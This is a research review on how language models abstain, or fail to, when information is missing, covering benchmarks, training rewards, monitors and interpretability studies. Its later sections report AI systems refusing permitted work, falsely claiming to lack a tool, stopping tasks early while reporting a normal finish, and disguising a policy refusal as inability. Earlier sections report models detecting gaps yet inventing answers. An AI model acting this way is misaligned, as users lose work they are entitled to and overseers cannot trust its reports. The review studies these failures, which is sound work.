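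The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Li and Gu saw the same thing in Qwen3-4B, which often identified a missing fact and then invented an answer. A model that rarely abstains may therefore still detect gaps but answer anyway, presumably because its training rewarded finished answers.

### Rewarding a model for stopping sooner

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behavior through training in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They first compared models with people. The 83 participants whose results they kept distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions at well above chance, and spent about as long on both. Every reasoning model tested abstained less reliably than people did. The models usually wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about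 answerable ones, although they needed at most about a quarter of that text to identify the missing information.

The researchers also compared six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. The reasoning models had a larger gap between their scores on answerable and unanswerable questions. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' result, which came from only two pairs, although the gap can also widen because a model gets better at answering.

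Their remedy is a reward called SURE, for "sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency". A second model reads the working sentence by sentence and finds the first one that notes missing information. If that is sentence *k* out of *n*, the reward is:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correctness − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Correctness is 1 for a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one, and otherwise 0. The fraction is the share of the working that comes after the model has noted the gap. Here is what three attempts at an unanswerable problem would earn if each noted the gap in its tenth sentence:

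| Attempt | Share of working after the gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at sentence 12 and abstains | 17% | 0.92 |
| Continues to sentence 40 and abstains | 75% | 0.63 |
| Continues to sentence 40 and guesses | 75% | 0.13 |

The formula has a loophole, because a model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap only at the end, where nothing would follow it. The researchers checked for this and found that the models shortened their working instead.

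They trained four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and compared SURE with two simpler rewards. One depended only on correctness, and the other also penalised long working. The table shows averages across the four models:

| Training | Change in accuracy, answerable questions | Tokens, answerable | Tokens, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,055 | 1,261 |
| Correctness only | −2 points | 1,068 | 1,170 |
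| Correctness and a length penalty | −9 points | 275 | 243 |
| SURE | −3 points | 689 | 591 |

SURE raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average, but all three rewards improved it, including the one that ignored length. The main cause was probably that about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and every reward gave credit for abstaining on them. SURE's added benefit is that the model produces much less text without the loss of accuracy that came with the plain length penalty.

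In training and testing, the prompt also warned the models that the question might lack necessary information and instructed them to stop as soon as they detected this. The clerk's assistant wouldn't get that hint.

### Counting expressions of doubt

A developer who can't retrain a model can monitor its reasoning and interrupt it. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by counting phrases such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". The researchers compared four models' reasoning on answerable and unanswerable versions of 400 school arithmetic problems, and kept 102 phrases that helped distinguish the two.

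A few such phrases are normal even when a problem has an answer, so the method needs to know how many are too many. The developer runs the chosen model on answerable problems and measures the average distance between phrases, *μ*, and the standard deviation of that distance, *σ*, both in tokens. If a new piece of working contains *N* phrases after *t* tokens, the excess is:

*Z* = (*N* − *t*/*μ*) / √(*tσ*²/*μ*³)

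Suppose the phrases normally come 200 tokens apart, with a standard deviation of 200. After 1,000 tokens the model should have written about five. If it has written twelve, *Z* is 7/√5, or about 3.1. The program checks every 250 tokens, and each check adds a chance of a false alarm, so the limit has to be stricter than for a single check. With eight checks and a 5% false-alarm target, the limit is about 2.5. *Z* is above that, so the program stops the model.

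This formula is approximate because it treats the distances as independent. A simpler rule avoids that assumption. The program records the highest density of phrases at any check for each answerable problem, then sets a single limit that only about 5% of those problems exceed. If later questions resemble the ones used to set the limit, the rule will wrongly stop at most 5% of answerable ones.

The researchers set the limits on school arithmetic and tested 12 reasoning models on four collections of mathematics problems, three of which came from other sources. These are the averages for the simpler rule:

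| Test | Model abstained without help | Rule stopped it, unanswerable | Rule stopped it, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 70.9% | 5.4% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 48.7% | 5.5% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 73.4% | 3.2% |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.5% | 75.3% | 2.6% |

A rule that counted phrases of doubt in the models' text caught about half to three-quarters of the unanswerable problems, yet the models almost never abstained in their final answers. The rule did worst on UMWP because many replies there ended before the first check at 250 tokens. A limit on length alone was much less reliable, and wrongly stopped the models on 21% of the answerable problems in MiP. A detector based on the model's internal activity wrongly stopped it on up to 41% of answerable problems in the less familiar tests.

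After the model stops, the clerk still needs to know what is missing, and the phrase "Without the details" doesn't identify page 7. Xie and colleagues leave the next step to the developer, who could have a model summarise the unfinished working or ask the user for clarification. The method also needs the model's full working, which a developer using a closed model may not receive, and it can't catch a model that invents a cap without expressing doubt.

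### A robot that has not seen enough

In the mathematics tests, a model has to look for the gap in only a few lines of text. A household robot has to compare a question with everything its camera has recorded, which seems to be much harder. Wu and colleagues, who collected the questions about wet floors and other household matters, built a benchmark called AbstainEQA from 1,636 answerable questions about indoor scenes and 1,636 that call for abstention. Human annotators wrote the unanswerable questions after watching the videos.

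The table shows how often two models from 2025 and a group of people abstained on unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models in the main comparison.

| Problem | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The video lacks the evidence | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.3% | 51.9% | 99.1% |
| The robot would have to touch something | What is in the closed box? | 60.9% | 25.1% | 98.7% |
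| False premise | What is the teddy bear made of? (There is none.) | 39.7% | 13.2% | 94.2% |
| Matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 13.4% | 75.2% |
| Several objects fit | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4.4% | 3.7% | 88.6% |
| All | | 42.8% | 22.2% | 91.2% |

Models did best when the video lacked the evidence and worst when a description fitted several objects. Agents in *AgentAbstain* likewise noticed missing tools far more often than conflicting documents. In these harder cases, the model has plausible material for an answer and nothing looks missing.

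Even the 86% may overstate how well Gemini compares the question with the video, because some questions, such as "Who put the vase on the table?", sound unanswerable from their wording alone. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to abstain, and its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 27% to 83%. The rate stayed at 83% when they replaced the images with random ones, and a version trained without images reached 86%. A simple classifier that used only the words in each question reached 85%. The trained model had apparently learned which questions sound unanswerable, so it might give the same reply to a question about a wet floor whether or not the robot had visited the bathroom.

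Prompting had a different drawback. A short instruction to consider abstaining raised the original model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 29% to 76%, but the share of its abstentions that were on questions it should have answered also rose, from 23% to 43%.

A robot that could move around to gather evidence reached the right place in 77% of trials with clear questions and 61% with ambiguous ones. It also processed 43% more images when the question was ambiguous. Sometimes it gave up too early, and sometimes it kept exploring rooms that couldn't settle the question.

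### A gap in the question or in the model

A model that notices a problem still has to work out whether the question is missing a fact or is complete but too hard for it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models can tell the two apart.

The UA-Bench benchmark has more than 3,500 questions. The unanswerable ones include mathematics problems with missing conditions and questions with no objective answer. The answerable ones are deliberately hard. They are either olympiad mathematics problems or factual questions that normally require a search but that the models had to attempt from memory. For each question, a model could give an answer, label the question "data uncertain", or label it "model uncertain", meaning that an answer exists but the model can't reach it.

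The researchers scored each label with F1, which is high only if a model uses the label on most of the questions it fits and few others.

| Model | Factual: right | Factual: gap in question, F1 | Factual: gap in model, F1 | Maths: right | Maths: gap in question, F1 | Maths: gap in model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3% | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8% | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3% | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5% | 82.5 | 86.6 |
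| GPT-5 mini | 2.4% | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6% | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 18.0% | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9% | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 14.4% | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0% | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Models that were good at answering questions were not necessarily good at explaining why they couldn't answer one. Gemini 3 Flash got the most factual questions right of all 18 models but was poor at recognising which ones it couldn't answer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more mathematics problems than the ordinary version, but scored zero for recognising its own limits, compared with the ordinary version's 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems teaches a model to expect a solution, so when it fails, it tends to attribute the failure to the question.

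For example, one question asked which joke somebody had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't answer it called the question vague. Models made the opposite mistake on a problem about two chocolate makers, which gave one worker's output only in terms of the other's. They introduced symbols for the unknown amounts, couldn't solve for them, and attributed the failure to their own limited ability. An assistant that made these mistakes would ask the clerk to clarify a question that was already clear, or pay for a stronger model when the problem lacked the information needed to solve it.

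The scores for gaps in the model are flawed because a hard question counts as beyond the model whenever the model doesn't answer it correctly, including when it declines to answer. A "model uncertain" label on an answerable question is therefore always scored as correct, even if the model could have found the answer. The accuracy columns are a partial safeguard, since a model that declined every question would get none right.

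Training can improve the labels. Qwen3-8B's score for recognising its own limits in mathematics rose from 18.7 to 60.8 after reinforcement learning on altered mathematics problems.

UA-Bench also helps check the earlier finding about reasoning, because a simple program reads the labels and no judge has to interpret a reply. The researchers tested ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3 at five sizes. At every size except the smallest, the reasoning version was worse at recognising gaps in the question, on both factual and mathematical tasks. So the effect that Kirichenko and colleagues found is unlikely to come only from their judge.

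### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

The newest models have mostly been tested on factual recall instead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from October 2026, covers business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. All its questions have answers, so it measures what a model does when it lacks the answer.

Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

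hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so a model that can answer most questions correctly can still have a high hallucination rate if it guesses on most of the rest.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, at 79%, and on net score, at 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, which leaves 9% partial or not attempted. Its hallucination rate is then about 12/21, or 57%, give or take several points because the published scores are rounded. Compare it with an invented model that knows less but rarely guesses:

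| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | about 57% |
| Invented cautious model | 50% | 2% | 48% | 48 | 4% |

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 is clearly better. If a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm, the cautious model is better. At three times the harm, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12 × 3 = 43 and the cautious model scores 50 − 2 × 3 = 44.

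Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of about 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, where third place is 64, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of all the questions, compared with about 12% for Fable 5.2. But a low hallucination rate alone isn't impressive, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has the next-lowest rate, at 8%.

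GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest net score, 44, on the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with an accuracy of 67%, so it gave wrong answers to about 24% of the questions. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 nevertheless halved its predecessor's share of wrong answers on the harder version.

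Some of that score may come from another model's answers. Anthropic's safeguards can redirect a request from Fable to a less restricted model, and Artificial Analysis labels the results "default fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its broader Intelligence Index on the original Fable 5. According to the article, the published scores combined both models' answers.

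These results are relevant to the clerk mainly when the assistant answers from memory. A model that rarely invents a founding date may still overlook a missing page, because noticing that a page is missing requires reading the contract closely rather than judging its own recall.

### What counts as an abstention

Apart from UA-Bench and AA-Omniscience, these abstention studies mostly use a language model to judge whether a reply is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues adapted their judge's instructions from CoCoNot, and Tsvilodub and colleagues reused them with minimal changes. Under these broad instructions, abstention includes "I don't know", a request for clarification, a reply that covers several interpretations, and in some cases an approximate answer with a disclaimer. For questions with a false premise, it even includes a bare "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that", which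 is indistinguishable from a safety refusal.

Wu and colleagues gave their judge nearly the opposite rule. Any candidate answer counts as an answer, however heavily the model hedges it. If the two judges followed their instructions literally, they would probably sort replies about the missing page like this:

| Reply to the clerk | AbstentionBench's judge | AbstainEQA's judge | Names the right gap? |
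|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Abstention | Abstention | No |
| "Probably within the cap, but I can't be sure." | Abstention | Answer | No |
| "Within the cap, assuming it is $60,000." | Abstention | Answer | Partly |
| "I can't tell, because the invoice has no date." | Abstention | Abstention | No |
| "I can't tell, because page 7 did not load." | Abstention | Abstention | Yes |

All five replies would raise a model's AbstentionBench score, but only the last tells the clerk what to do. The stricter judge excludes the guesses but gives full credit to a reply that blames the date.

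The stricter rule can also penalise a good reply. If a room has two white cabinets, "The left one holds a vase and the right one holds books" is probably more useful than asking which cabinet the user means. Wu and colleagues' judge would count the first reply as an answer, and so as a failure to abstain. This may partly explain the very low scores on questions where several objects fit, although many models did just pick one.

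Judges also make mistakes. The AbstentionBench judge agreed with people on 88% of a sample of replies, and about one in seven of the replies it classed as abstentions were not abstentions. The sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answering general questions. It included no reasoning models and none of the altered mathematics and science problems, which are central to the benchmark's best-known finding. The judge's prompt also includes a label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. If the label marks a question as unanswerable, the judge might well count a borderline reply as an abstention.

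These flaws matter more for the scores themselves than for comparisons between two models scored by the same judge. They also make it risky to compare 53% on AbstentionBench with 43% on AbstainEQA, or to treat either figure as the share of cases in which a user would learn what was missing.

### Testing whether a model names the right gap

A better test would start from complete cases and remove one item from each, such as the page with the cap. The researchers would confirm that the remaining documents support more than one answer, so that abstaining is correct. The model would then have to name the missing item in a separate field, so that a program or a person could check it against the item removed.

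Each case also needs controls that ask the same question, because AbstainEQA shows how much a model can learn from wording alone. In one control, the clerk's contract would be complete. In another, it would lack a page of signatures that the question doesn't depend on, so the model should answer as usual. A model that reports every missing page would do well on the original case but fail this second control.

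After the model abstains, the most useful step would be for the researchers to supply exactly the information requested in its output and run the question again. The model should then answer correctly if the request was for page 7, but would still be unable to answer if the request was for the invoice date.

Suppose a model abstains on 90 of 100 contracts with a missing page, correctly identifies the missing page in 60 cases, and answers correctly in 50 once it has the page. AbstentionBench's method would score this model at 90%. The clerk would get a usable result from half the contracts, and in 30 cases would look for the wrong thing or not know what to look for.

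Parts of this test exist. In *QuestBench*, the model picks its question from a list, which is much easier than noticing the gap unprompted. *RefusalBench* checks the type of problem but not the specific item. *SWE-Clar* comes close to testing the final step, but all its requests are incomplete, so it can't show whether an agent would also ask when it has everything it needs.

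## Are inability and refusal separate inside the model?

When a model invents a spending cap, the reply doesn't show whether the model failed to detect that it lacked the figure or detected this and answered anyway. The developer has to improve detection in the first case, and get the model to report what it detected in the second. Researchers examine the model's internal activity to tell the two cases apart. The same methods can show how far inability is separate from refusal, and so whether a developer can change one without affecting the other.

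### The argument from the output layer

On one view, a language model has no state for "I don't know" because all it produces is a spread of probability over words. The last step in a model, called softmax, takes a score *z* for every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of word *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all words

The probabilities always add up to 1, even when the assistant lacks the fact it needs. Suppose it has written "The cap is" without having page 7, and gives four round amounts a probability of one quarter each. It would give the same probabilities to four colors if asked to name any one of them, although no fact is missing in that case. The general level of the scores can't separate the cases either, because softmax discards it. With four words to choose from, four scores of 1 and four scores of 9 both give probabilities of one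 quarter each.

Training a model to write "I don't know" doesn't add a separate channel for abstaining, since those words compete for probability with all the others. On this view, abstention is a learned phrase that a model may produce or omit for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

The argument is right about the output layer, but that is only the model's last step. At least one defender of the argument accepts that earlier layers may hold the distinction and that the output layer loses it. That loss applies only to a single word, and over a whole sentence, a model that has detected the missing page can report it. The dispute is therefore whether earlier layers contain such a state and whether it affects what the model writes, and experiments can test both.

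### What a direction is and how to test it

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, each list has 2,560 numbers. To look for a sign of unanswerability, researchers run many answerable and unanswerable questions through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a list of numbers called a direction.

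If each list had two numbers, the average might be (1, 4) for answerable questions and (3, 4) for unanswerable ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two groups. For a new question at (2.8, 5), the first number is close to the unanswerable average, and the second doesn't matter.

This is only a correlation, and the direction might reflect something irrelevant, such as question length. To test causation, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model processes an answerable question, which moves (1, 4) to (3, 4). If the model then abstains, and adding a random direction of the same size has little effect, the direction helps cause abstention.

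In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) applied this method to questions about a supplied passage. They computed candidate directions at every layer of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They kept the direction that, when added, most raised the chance of a reply beginning with "un", the first fragment of "unanswerable". Activations along this direction identified about 84% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 82% for Gemma.

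An ordinary classifier trained on the same activations did slightly better than the direction on questions from the same dataset. On other datasets, its detection rate fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction. The direction therefore seems to capture something more general than the wording of one dataset. But it worked less well on questions with false premises, and the cut-off between answerable and unanswerable questions had to change from one dataset to the next.

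Adding the direction at the highest strength tested made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered these rates to 19% and 2%. The direction strongly affects whether the models abstain, even when the answer is in the passage.

A developer who runs an open model could use the direction's score to set a status field before the model writes anything, though the score wouldn't identify the missing page.

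### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind such replies in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They broke the model's activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features influenced which others.

The model didn't know the name Michael Batkin. When researchers asked which sport he plays, it apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question drove this reply. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

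The researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model stopped apologizing and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The same misfire can happen without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. They suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't give a correct title. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model declined to answer.

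This circuit uses familiarity with a name as a proxy for knowing the fact. If the clerk's supplier is a famous company, its name might also suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the contract is private and the page with the cap is missing. Nobody has tested that case, but it would fit the pattern.

Safety refusals in the same model come from a different mechanism. Features for particular dangers activate general "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal. Both kinds of reply tend to begin with "I apologize", so a reader can't tell from the opening words which mechanism produced them.

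These results suggest that abstention is more than a phrase, because the researchers could change the reply by changing earlier activity related to what the model recognizes. But the results come from a few worked examples in one model. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

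### Detected but not reported

The clearest evidence that models can detect missing information and still answer comes from video. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 matched pairs of cases made with a physics simulator. In some pairs, for example, one video shows where a ball ends up, while in the other a wall hides the result or the video stops too early. Other pairs use the same complete video for both cases, but one case has an unanswerable question, such as one about a ball of a color that never appears.

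The main score multiplies a model's accuracy on answerable cases by the difference between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable ones. A model that always or never abstains scores zero. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.29 and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable cases. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort abstained on 10% of them.

An instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised GPT-5's abstention rate on such cases to 57%, while its abstention rate on answerable cases rose only from 0.6% to 1.4%. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many of the unanswerable cases from the answerable ones, but it needed the instruction to use that distinction. In Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model, abstentions on answerable cases rose from 3% to 26%.

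The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, using one kind of case, and tested it on another kind. In the best combination, the classifier ranked a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one 91% of the time. The figure was still 87% when the only unanswerable cases they included were those for which the model had made up an answer.

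The weakest combination scored 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers picked the best layer for each combination after seeing the test results. The signal is real for many combinations, but a developer couldn't count on it for every kind of missing evidence.

Adding the direction for unanswerability raised Qwen's abstention rate on answerable videos from 0% to 1% with an ordinary prompt, and from 11% to 54% with the instruction about insufficient evidence. Pramono and colleagues infer that the ordinary prompt keeps the internal signal from affecting the reply. This seems to vary by model, since LLaVA-Video-7B's abstention rate rose from 13% to 50% even with the ordinary prompt.

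These results also weaken the argument from the output layer. Softmax works the same way under both prompts, so it can't explain why an extra instruction recovers so many abstentions. The model's learned tendency to answer is a more likely cause.

### What different kinds of inability share

Lim and colleagues tested whether different kinds of inability have anything in common inside the model. They took passages without the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems, and questions with false premises, and found a direction for each in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

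They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarities were between 0.24 and 0.57, so the three kinds of inability overlap only partly. The single direction that best fits all three accounted for 55% to 67% of their combined variation. It would have accounted for 33% if the three had been at right angles.

Adding this shared direction made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of questions they had previously answered. These questions came from the same three sources but were not used to find the direction. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set separate from those sources, the rate was 88% to 93%. Adding a random direction of the same size never made the models abstain on more than 13%.

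The judge counted a reply as an abstention even if it also contained an answer, so these abstention rates can overstate how often a model withheld an answer. On the three original sources, Qwen abstained in 88% of cases by this rule but gave no answer in only 28%. Llama gave no answer in 97%.

The researchers also found a direction for safety refusal by comparing harmful and harmless requests. They added each direction in turn while asking who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). With the abstention direction, Llama replied that there was no record of such a person, and Gemma called the question a trick. With the refusal direction, Llama replied, "I can't provide information on that," and Gemma described itself as "helpful and harmless" and declined because the content would be sexual.

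Across a larger set of questions, 87% to 96% of replies under the abstention direction referred to missing information, uncertainty or a false premise. Under the refusal direction, 96% to 100% used safety or policy language. So the two directions produce recognizably different replies, even at the same layer and strength.

However, the abstention direction doesn't make those replies true. Llama invented a reason for not naming Cleopatra, which makes its reply a false inconclusive. A reply that says information is missing therefore doesn't show that the model has detected a real gap.

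### How much abstention and refusal overlap

Other researchers have compared inability with safety refusal and reached very different results. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found the directions for inability and safety refusal almost unrelated in Llama 3.1 8B. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found them closely aligned in six models. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, separated ambiguous questions from questions about things the model can't know, and found that the direction for each overlapped slightly with the one for safety refusal.

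| Study | Kind of inability compared with safety refusal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguous questions | 0.09 |
| Itai and colleagues | Questions about fictional things | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | The component shared by three kinds | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Requests about fictional or unsupported things | 0.70 to 0.79 |

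A similarity of 0.19 is small but probably more than chance, because two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

The prompts are a more likely reason for the disagreement than the choice of model, which can't explain all of it because Aaliyan and Lim et al. both tested Llama 3.1 8B. A direction captures everything that differs between two groups of prompts, including topic and style. If the harmful requests are about weapons and the unanswerable questions are about sport, the two directions will differ for reasons unrelated to refusal.

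Son and colleagues controlled for this with 213 sets of four similar prompts. A set might use the question "How can I find the phone number for...?" with a fictional person, a real private person, and two harmless alternatives that the model should answer. This should give a fairer comparison, but it may also overstate the overlap, since the prompts cover topics such as access to personal data and misuse of computers, where a model could treat even a request about a fictional target as unsafe.

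They also found that the overlap was lopsided. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from harmless requests was right 80% to 86% of the time on missing knowledge. A classifier trained on missing knowledge was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

Their explanation is that the model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason, mostly in its last layers. The direction common to both kinds of refusal favored words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two kinds separated words such as "presently" from words such as "privacy" and "illegal". If this is right, a model could correctly withhold an answer but give the wrong reason, as GPT-4o often did on *RefusalBench*.

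Evidence from Joad and colleagues fits this account. They found directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, covering requests that ranged from incomplete to harmful. Many of the directions were quite dissimilar, but adding any of them made the model decline both harmless and harmful prompts more often. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model decline, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing context.

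When Itai and colleagues added their direction for ambiguity, Qwen3-4B stopped inventing a date for an unspecified bill about the Pledge of Allegiance and asked which bill the user meant. This is one example, but it suggests that adding a direction for a specific kind of gap can produce a more useful reply than steering the model toward abstaining in general.

### Changing one behavior and testing both

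Lim and colleagues found that weakening abstention also weakened the models' safety refusals, even though they had identified the abstention direction using only harmless questions.

The reverse effect is less consistent. When Aaliyan weakened Llama's safety refusals, its abstention rate went from 82% to 88%, a difference that could be chance. But in an example from Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B expressed uncertainty about a film character who doesn't exist, then invented an actress for the character after an intervention on the safety direction.

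Even when two directions have low similarity, a developer may not be able to change one behavior without affecting the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, makes the general point that directions at right angles may still affect each other when somebody changes one of them. For example, later layers may combine the signals, so that a change along one direction alters later activity along the other.

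These experiments edited activations directly, mainly in small open models, whereas most developers reduce unnecessary "I don't know" replies by changing prompts or retraining the model. The size of the effect may well differ in an ordinary product. Some evidence suggests that the two behaviors also interact in training. Son and colleagues trained models on both kinds of refusal in different orders. When safety came first and knowledge second, the models refused harmful requests but lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct factual answers. The opposite order largely avoided these losses.

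Developers who reduce unnecessary "I don't know" replies should therefore retest safety before release. For the accounts assistant, this means running the same four sets of requests before and after the change:

| Requests | What the assistant should do | What a worse result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with every necessary page | Answer | More false inconclusives |
| Contracts without the page that states the cap | Report the missing page | More invented caps |
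| Harmful or forbidden requests | Refuse | Weaker safety |
| Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones | Answer | More unnecessary refusals |

A team that looks only at the first row could see a clear improvement and miss a drop in the third. A team that adjusts safety refusals should likewise check that the assistant still reports missing pages. Lim and colleagues recommend auditing in both directions, which takes few resources compared with training a model.

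## When "inconclusive" is the wrong report

Suppose every page of the contract loads, but the assistant still reports that page 7 is missing. The clerk reloads the file, gets the same reply, and calls the contract manager to ask about a cap that the assistant already had. This false inconclusive is harder to notice than an invented cap because it looks like caution. Researchers usually measure this mistake with the over-abstention rate, which Itai and colleagues define as the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains.

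### Claiming to lack access

In January 2026, a user asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the time, and the model replied that it had no access to a clock. But its instructions mentioned that it had a Linux command line, where the command "date" would have given the time. When the user objected, the model ran the command and answered.

The user recorded six such denials in ten days. After the second, they saved an instruction telling the model to check its tools before claiming it couldn't do something. In the third case, the model searched the web for the time, found nothing useful, and again claimed to have no clock. Two later denials came while the user and the model were discussing this mistake.

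The user didn't count the times the model answered properly, so these cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. They suggest, though, that a general reminder is a weak remedy. "I have no access to a clock" is true of many language models, which may be why this one repeated it without checking. Ordinary software can catch such claims by comparing them with the list of tools the model has.

A real fault doesn't always justify an inconclusive output. Liu and colleagues accept a tool failure as grounds for stopping only if the tool is necessary, keeps failing, and has no substitute. If page 7 fails to load but the archive holds a second copy of the contract, the assistant should open that copy before it reports anything to the clerk.

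### Dismissing real news as invented

The same failure to check can lead a model to reject a true report. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case at Workloft, a company that uses AI to filter the morning's news. In August 2026, the filter selected Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a specification for letting AI agents operate laboratory and factory equipment. A second AI agent flagged it as a probable hallucination, partly because a detail about resetting a quantum computer's laser in 6 seconds instead of 150 sounded made up. The announcement was real, and opening Anthropic's page was enough to confirm it.

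If the agent had called the news false, its answer would have been wrong. Instead, it advised against trusting the item until somebody found the source. That is closer to an inconclusive output, but the agent could have looked for the source itself. According to Churchill, a model can't distinguish an event after its training data ends from an invention. Workloft had seen this before, when a panel of models unanimously rejected a genuine research finding because its dates seemed to be in the future. The false rejections stopped after the company gave the panel the current date.

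### Stopping early

An agent can also stop long before it has used the time or money available. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max had a feasible research task but had written only a hypothesis, and no experiment code, after four turns and about 65 seconds. It then output a message that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. The run ended with the status "end_turn", the same value a finished job would produce.

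Permission to ask questions may sometimes lead an agent to give up too early. In an example from *Drift-Bench* (2026), a search returned "No result found". An agent that couldn't ask for clarification went on to the next part of the task and succeeded. When allowed to ask, the agent gave up without asking anything. This is only one pair of runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

We can't tell from either case why the agent stopped. Training that makes abstention too attractive can produce similar behavior, but so could an agent mistakenly judging that its job was done. A developer can at least check how much of its allowed effort an agent used, and resume any run that stopped after one minute of an allowed hour.

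### Presenting a refusal as inability

Suppose the clerk isn't cleared to see the contract, and the assistant replies that page 7 didn't load. The clerk will waste time looking for a page they aren't allowed to read.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a possible example from a long conversation with one model. The model repeatedly claimed to lack information, and the user suspected that a rule barred it from judging its provider negatively. The paper also interprets the replies as a policy limit presented as inability. This is plausible, but the replies alone can't prove that such a rule existed.

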